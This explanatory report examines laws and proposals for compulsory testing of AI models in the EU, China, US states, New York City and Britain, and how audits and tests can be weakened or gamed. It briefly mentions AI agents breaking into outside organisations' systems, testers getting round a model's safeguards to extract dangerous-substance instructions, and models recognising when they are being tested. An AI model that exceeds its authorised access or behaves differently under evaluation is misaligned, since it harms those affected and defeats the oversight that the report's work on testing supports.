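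The Act also has rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring software. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed these rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### What the EU has enforced so far

For the first year, the Commission couldn't penalise developers who ignored their duties under Article 55. Its AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The UK institute had none of these powers when some developers didn't give it access to their models.

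The AI Office prefers to begin with talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if the talks aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

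In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In those incidents, over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies requests because it judged the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The Commission's technology chief said the requests covered external evaluation as well as security and monitoring. They illustrate what a legal power can add to voluntary disclosure, although lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

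Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments. Uuk also describes an open letter that urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The letter warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

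Regulators need staff to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### China's question banks

Of these jurisdictions, only China sets pass marks for a chatbot's answers. Under its 2023 Interim Measures, public AI services must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if they could shape opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Measures govern services directly and supporting documents supply the practical detail.

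The current supporting document is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the registration process. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard, sets out these tests:

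| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of them |
| Whether the service refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it shouldn't refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

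These tests have strengths. People have to read at least 1,000 answers, so a provider can't leave all the grading to a second model. A chatbot that refused everything would fail the third test. Providers also have to update the banks at least once a month, so the banks should stay useful longer than fixed public benchmarks do.

But a service can pass while failing badly on some risks. The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that involve political, violent or discriminatory content, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000, a service could give unsafe answers to all 50 questions on each of four risks and still score 90%. The refusal test is stricter, but its bank of 500 needs only 20 questions per risk. A service could answer all 20 terrorism questions it should refuse and still refuse 96% overall.

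The provider can also write its own questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible, but the instructions for building the test banks don't require different questions for training and for the final test, so a provider could contaminate its own test by using the same ones for both.

The 31 risks differ greatly from those in the EU's Code. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination by region or occupation, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. The list does not mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, although a catch-all for other illegal content might cover some dangerous instructions. A Chinese developer could pass every test and still know little about whether its model could help someone hack into a power grid.

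Outsiders can't tell how well the system works, because the standard requires services to disclose their limitations and models to users, but not their test scores. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, yet its latest model in Stanford's AI Index had no responsible-AI results. The company may have run thousands of test questions without publishing the scores. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

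### American states mostly require a published plan

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, and a similar delay could now be illegal. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer whose new model would earn $1 million a day would lose the same amount by delaying its release by one day.

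Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The aim is to learn enough about the risks to write better policies later.

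SB 53 does more than a pure disclosure law because a company can break it by ignoring its own framework, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give every new model 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Skipping those tests would violate the law. If the company promised only to "consider cyber risks where appropriate", that promise would be hard to break. The law makes existing promises firmer, but it may also encourage companies to promise less.

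Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to use third-party evaluators, but the requirement met fierce opposition and isn't in the signed text. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used third-party evaluators.

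The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't start until 2028. An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but might find nothing wrong if the developer had promised very little.

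The state laws also cover fewer hazards than EU law does. CSIS notes that they define catastrophic risk by very high levels of harm, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The state laws won't do much about the bias and privacy results missing from model cards.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias tests of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An employer that breaks the law can face a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

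The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the software advances 100 of 200 men (50%) and 84 of 200 women (42%). The women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

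For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%), notices to candidates from 13 (3%), and both from only 11. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit report.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because many may not have used hiring software, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight they give its score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it didn't apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law, a situation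 Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they may have missed notices that candidates received only after applying.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. It didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked.

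Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit, because publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing the audit.

### How a compulsory test becomes a formality

An employer can also publish an audit that shows very little. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8.

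The choice of data can make an audit worthless. Auditors are supposed to use records of real candidates but may use "test data" if there are too few. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had generated the candidates' scores at random. Random scores will usually show little bias, even if the software is biased against real people. An audit with real data may still include few or none of the employer's own candidates, because the law allows auditors to pool records from several companies that use the same tool.

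Missing data can also hide a problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was unknown, and in several this was true of most candidates. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference it could make. If a tool advanced s of a group's n known candidates, and x more candidates are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

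Besides the 200 women, of whom 84 were selected, there might be another 40 candidates who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 84/240, or 35%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If the software advanced all 40, the ratio would be 1.03. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate a range might be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that candidates with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

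An official-looking verdict can make a weak audit more misleading. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Developers of frontier models would have similar opportunities under a badly written law. They could choose an easy benchmark, allow one attempt per task, or report an average that hides the worst hazard. Compulsory audits don't necessarily solve this, because the company under audit often chooses the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found both regulated companies and their third-party auditors had reported false data. Illinois, which is preparing its own audits, could face the same problem.

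### Was the law weak, or its enforcement?

The city did very little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

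DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Candidates also had little reason to complain if they didn't know that software had screened them.

The maximum penalty was large enough to matter. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation could cost an employer $547,500 a year. If complying would cost $50,000, including the legal risk of publishing a bad result, the employer would save money on average by complying if the chance of getting the full penalty was above about 9%. But as of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, so employers had little reason to think the chance was anywhere near that high.

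The weak results are therefore poor evidence that compulsory testing can't work. But stricter enforcement would fix only some of the problems. Inspectors could punish an employer that plainly used a covered tool and published nothing, and they could insist on details that the law requires, such as the date the employer first used the tool, which 86% of the audits omitted. They would have more trouble with an employer that gave the software's score slightly less weight and declared itself exempt, or with an audit that lawfully left out candidates of unknown race. The city would have to rewrite its rules to deal with those cases.

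Britain's device-security law suggests that clear duties can matter more than frequent fines. Enforcement was also gentle there, but compliance among popular brands rose, probably in part because anyone can check whether a manufacturer has a contact page for security flaws. In New York, by contrast, trained students often failed to find a notice or an audit in the 30 minutes they had, despite clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Even an employer that had published neither might not have broken the law, because it might have been exempt.

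It should be easier to tell which of the few large AI developers a law covers, but the EU still relies partly on developers to report that they are building a model that Article 55 covers.

DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Audits from the next few years should give better evidence of what the law can do when enforced.

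### Are frontier developers testing more than before?

No good before-and-after comparison exists yet for the EU or California. The largest developers' safety documents have improved since early 2025, which could be partly due to California's law, the EU's duties, pressure from the White House, or the greater danger of newer models. Better documents also don't prove that developers run more tests.

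One early case shows that the EU's testing duty didn't guarantee broad testing while nobody could enforce it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, nearly two months after Article 55 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that the company had run no evaluations for chemical risk, although chemical weapons fall under one of the four hazards the Code singles out. This wasn't necessarily a violation, because developers can comply with the Act in different ways.

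The most informative EU records are developers' answers to the AI Office's questions, which go to the regulator rather than the public. If the AI Office published how many tests each developer ran on comparable models before and after August 2026, outsiders could see whether enforcement had changed the amount of testing. In the US, researchers could compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, but there may be too few in either group to learn much.

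Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step and argue that California still has to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will struggle to tell whether a developer tests thoroughly or only describes its testing well.

### Do the laws rely on open tools?

None of these laws requires developers to use Inspect, PyRIT or any other named open tool. Article 55 comes closest because it refers to standardised tools that reflect the state of the art. A developer could run an open harness to help meet that duty, but downloading one wouldn't be enough. In China, an open harness could send the questions and record the answers, but the provider would still need a question bank that meets the standard and people to check the answers. The American state laws leave the choice of tools to developers.

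Better open tools could raise the legal minimum for testing in the EU, even though the rules don't name them. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If an open harness made it routine to give a model ten attempts at each hacking task, a developer that allowed only one would find it hard to argue that its elicitation was state of the art.

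New York City employers didn't lack software. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio on a pocket calculator, but needs accurate data and an employer willing to publish the result.

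## What do supporters and opponents of compulsory testing propose?

Supporters want a law that gives officials or independent auditors the right to test the most powerful AI models. Most opponents accept that somebody should test these models but want developers to stay free to refuse. The British government's main objection is that the country could lose access to foreign models if it passed a testing law. That risk is real for Britain, but it matters much less for the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The other objections are mostly reasons to write a law carefully.

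### The case for a legal duty

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that Britain relies too heavily on developers' consent. AISI, the UK's testing institute, is not a regulator. The committee says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety.

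The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework, five of which closely match what a testing requirement is meant to secure. Britain has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of developers' claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also suggests a broader legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

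Officials and a developer may already have disagreed in this way. In June, during the Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch. The decision to launch was Anthropic's alone. It doesn't prove that the company was reckless, because a skilled tester can usually find some weakness and a developer may fix the worst ones in time.

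In January, someone in Parliament asked what the government could do to stop the release of a model that AISI considered a serious weapons risk. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use. Under this approach, a medical regulator might deal with a chatbot that gives health advice, and a financial regulator with one that approves loans. It works less well for a general-purpose model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, because no regulator supervises that use. In April, Narayan said that "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated this way, which allows for an exception for frontier models.

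Three American proposals from the autumn of 2026 also call for compulsory testing. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). A week later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to the Senate's leaders. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

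| Proposal | Testing it would require | What would back it up |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Access for official testers, independent checks of developers' claims, and safety evidence before release | A power to restrict or halt deployment |
| OpenAI | Common testing protocols, independent assessment, and alignment evaluations before deployment | A developer couldn't deploy a model until it got through the alignment evaluation |
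| Coalition letter | Independent evaluation before a model's use inside or outside the company, and compulsory audits | Enforceable standards written by the government |
| Senator Cantwell | Continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits | Undecided, but possibly civil or criminal penalties |

Cantwell's plan would divide testing by type of hazard. An aide suggested that national security experts could test whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. NIST, the standards agency, would write and update the standards. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill that provided only for voluntary testing standards.

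OpenAI's position seems to have moved too. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company's chief executive urged Congress to reject government approvals before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department. The June and September positions may be compatible. Under an approval system, an official decides whether a model can go on sale, whereas a developer could pass an evaluation gate by meeting a standard, without anyone's permission. The strength of the gate would depend on who set the standard and who graded the test. OpenAI has accepted some outside control over this, since one of its executives endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

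The coalition is much less willing to let companies shape the standards. It argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It also wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, says a federal standard would need to address the "patchwork" of state laws. Whether states can go further could matter as much as the content of the federal tests. If Congress required only a yearly report and overrode state laws, it would cancel the independent audits that Illinois plans to start in 2028 and leave developers with fewer duties than before.

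### Would a testing law cost Britain access to AI?

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the main reason is that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislates. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

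Access to advanced models is valuable for security as well as business. Reynolds argues that Britain may need these models to deal with the risks they create, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). AISI's early tests also help officials prepare for what a new model can do. If cooperation became compulsory, a developer that now gives AISI a version without safeguards might provide only what the law requires.

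Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether developers would accept those terms depends on how much they would lose. Suppose a developer expects to earn £500 million a year from British customers. A £10 million test that delayed the launch by a month would cost it about £52 million, so it would still want to sell in Britain. But if a bad result reduced £20 billion of sales elsewhere by 3%, the developer would lose another £600 million, more than it expects to earn in Britain in a year. Developers might therefore fear the publicity more than the test. A law could reduce that fear by keeping results confidential at first, but the public would then learn less.

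The EU's experience gives Byrne some support. EU law already requires testing, and most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice. But Britain is a smaller market, so developers could leave it more easily.

Britain could lose access even if it avoids regulation. In July, after the US restricted some models, another Commons committee warned that scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). A testing law could still make this danger worse, so the warning doesn't refute Reynolds.

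Neither side has a good answer for open-weight models developed abroad. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights can't easily keep them from British users, so those users are unlikely to lose access. But if the developer sells nothing in Britain, it has little reason to obey a British law. Britain could regulate the companies that host or sell such models, or try to reach an international agreement.

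The government prefers an international agreement, and plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with technical standards and independent verification. The AI minister told Parliament that no country can address these risks alone (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The government is also spending £115 million on AI biosecurity and on a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In September, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the minister's view that testing is not enough. Better defences would help against models that no British tester sees, but they don't give anyone a reason to test a model before its release.

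Other British officials want testing to go further. On 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. According to Business Quarter, she compared this with safety assessments for aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI globally each year with AISI's £80 million.

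### Is the science of testing good enough?

A compulsory test could be unreliable. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) calls AI safety an emerging concept and notes disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) says frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. If models often recognise when they are being tested, as recent evidence suggests, a law requiring tests could give the public false confidence.

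How much this matters depends on what follows from a bad result. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 8 | 2 |
| 90 safe models | 18 | 72 |

A law that banned every flagged model would block 18 safe models to stop 8 dangerous ones. If flagged models were instead examined more closely, experts would have 26 models to study rather than 100. The test's unreliability is therefore a much stronger argument against an automatic ban than against compulsory testing. It is also an argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, because 2 dangerous models passed.

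Weak science is also a problem for voluntary testing. In a Lords debate in January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the government warned that without shared scientific understanding "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". Compulsory access could help build that understanding by letting testers see models from uncooperative developers too. Testers now learn mainly from companies that volunteer, which may be unusually careful.

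### Would a law keep bad tests in place?

A law that named a particular test could keep requiring it long after the test had become inadequate for newer models, because Parliament or Congress can take years to amend a law.

Supporters of regulation mostly want the law to set a general duty and leave the details to someone who can change them quickly. In June, one peer called for "principles-based, outcomes-focused, inputs-understood legislation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Cantwell would let NIST update its standards as risks change, and the Commons committee wants regulation to become more flexible.

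However, flexibility makes a law harder to enforce. A duty to "test adequately for biological risks" can last for decades, but a developer and a regulator could argue for months over what it means. Requiring developers to run 500 particular questions would be clear, but the questions might soon be useless. A sensible compromise would be to put a general duty in the statute and have a regulator review the specific tests every six months or so.

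The choice of which hazards to test for will probably remain political. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body with "teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. The committee's concerns include discrimination and privacy, while the American coalition focuses on catastrophe. A law written to address one group's concerns could easily leave out the other's.

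### Would small developers pay the most?

Many testing costs don't shrink with the size of the company. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.4% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 20% from one earning $10 million. Large companies could therefore support regulation partly because it would hurt smaller competitors. Stanciuc notes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and suggests that OpenAI's list suits firms with plenty of resources.

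A revenue threshold like New York's $500 million would protect small developers. But a small company could still release a dangerous model, especially by adapting someone else's open weights. OpenAI asks for rules based on capability, which would cover the small company too. Somebody would have to test a model, though, to find out whether the law covers it.

Free tools could support a law that requires every developer above a modest size to run a short, inexpensive screening test and reserves more expensive testing for models that score highly. A regulator would need to repeat some of the tests, because a developer could cheat or make only a weak effort to draw out the model's abilities.

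### Could companies regulate themselves?

Londono, of the Cato Institute, welcomed the September accord as a step towards self-regulation. Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers know their own models best and can change a test as soon as it stops working.

Knowing a model well doesn't give its developer a reason to publish bad news or delay a profitable release. The nuclear industry's voluntary scheme seems to have worked much better than the chemical industry's, probably because a powerful regulator backed it. Self-regulation might therefore work best when the law lets officials step in if a company ignores its own rules.

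### Three ways to combine free tools with a law

Each design below combines a legal duty to test with free tools that would do part of the testing.

| What a testing requirement is meant to secure | Regulator runs secret tests | Following guidance counts as compliance | Licensed auditors use shared tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are run | Yes | Usually, though developers may choose another method | Yes |
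| They cover the right hazards | If the regulator can write good questions | Only the hazards in the guidance | If the licence rules name them |
| Testers have enough access and make enough effort | Access, yes; effort depends on the regulator's skill | Mostly up to the developer | Yes, if the law gives auditors strong rights |
| Bad results are disclosed | To the regulator | Only if the guidance requires it | To the regulator, if auditors must report them |
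| Bad results have consequences | Only with a power to restrict release | Only if the guidance sets limits | Only if a failed audit blocks release |

A regulator could use public software, such as Inspect, to run questions that developers haven't seen. Developers could learn how the test works by examining the software and practising on sample questions. If a developer disputed its score, an independent expert could review the log with both sides' agreement.

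Keeping the questions secret would be difficult, because a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers and the developer could record every question. If the regulator drew 200 questions at random from a pool of 1,000 for each test, the developer would on average have seen 1,000 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 672 of them, after five tests. The regulator could run the model on its own secure computers, but developers may refuse to hand over valuable weights unless the law compels them. Without the weights, the regulator would need to keep paying experts to write new questions.

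A law could instead impose a general duty and treat developers as complying if they follow approved guidance, which lawyers call a safe harbour. This would give small developers a clear list of things to do, and officials could update the guidance without a new law. The British government is considering whether to strengthen protections for autonomous AI through a planned statutory code of practice on cyber security, although that code would address security rather than a general duty to test models.

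Developers might do only what the guidance recommends. The International Network's advice, for example, leaves out red teaming and tests of AI agents. If a law treated that document as sufficient, a developer could follow it without checking whether its agent could hack into a bank. The law could prevent this by withdrawing the protection when a developer knows about a serious hazard that the guidance doesn't cover. Approved guidance could also expire after a year unless officials renewed it.

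A law could require developers to hire government-licensed outside auditors. A Lords committee recommended something close to this in 2024, calling for "accredited standards and common auditing methods", according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent evaluation and auditor standards.

This design could give testers the deepest access. An auditor inside the company could find results the company had left out of its model cards. Shared tools would let another auditor repeat the work.

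The main weakness is that auditors may want to please the companies that pay them. New York City's audits of hiring software show how a friendly auditor can produce an impressive report from very poor data. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fee. It could also repeat some audits at random. If it repeated one in four, an auditor who falsified six would have an 82% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.75⁶). That would deter cheating only if the regulator could detect a false audit by repeating it, and then revoked the auditor's licence.

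### What free tools would do under each plan

If testing remained voluntary, outsiders would depend on free tools for much of their checking, and they would still need a developer's permission to test unreleased models. Auditors hired under the September accord could ask for logs in a common format. The Manchester Compact would be easier to verify if countries ran the same tests on the same software.

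Under the supporters' plans, the tools would mainly make the law cheaper to follow and enforce. NIST could publish its standards with working software, so that developers would know exactly how to run each test. That would make Cantwell's continuous testing more practical, because a developer could repeat the automated tests whenever it updated a model. OpenAI's common protocols could work the same way.

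The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also hopes Britain can become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe. Since anyone can download Inspect for free, foreign customers would mostly pay for expert testers and test questions that nobody else has.
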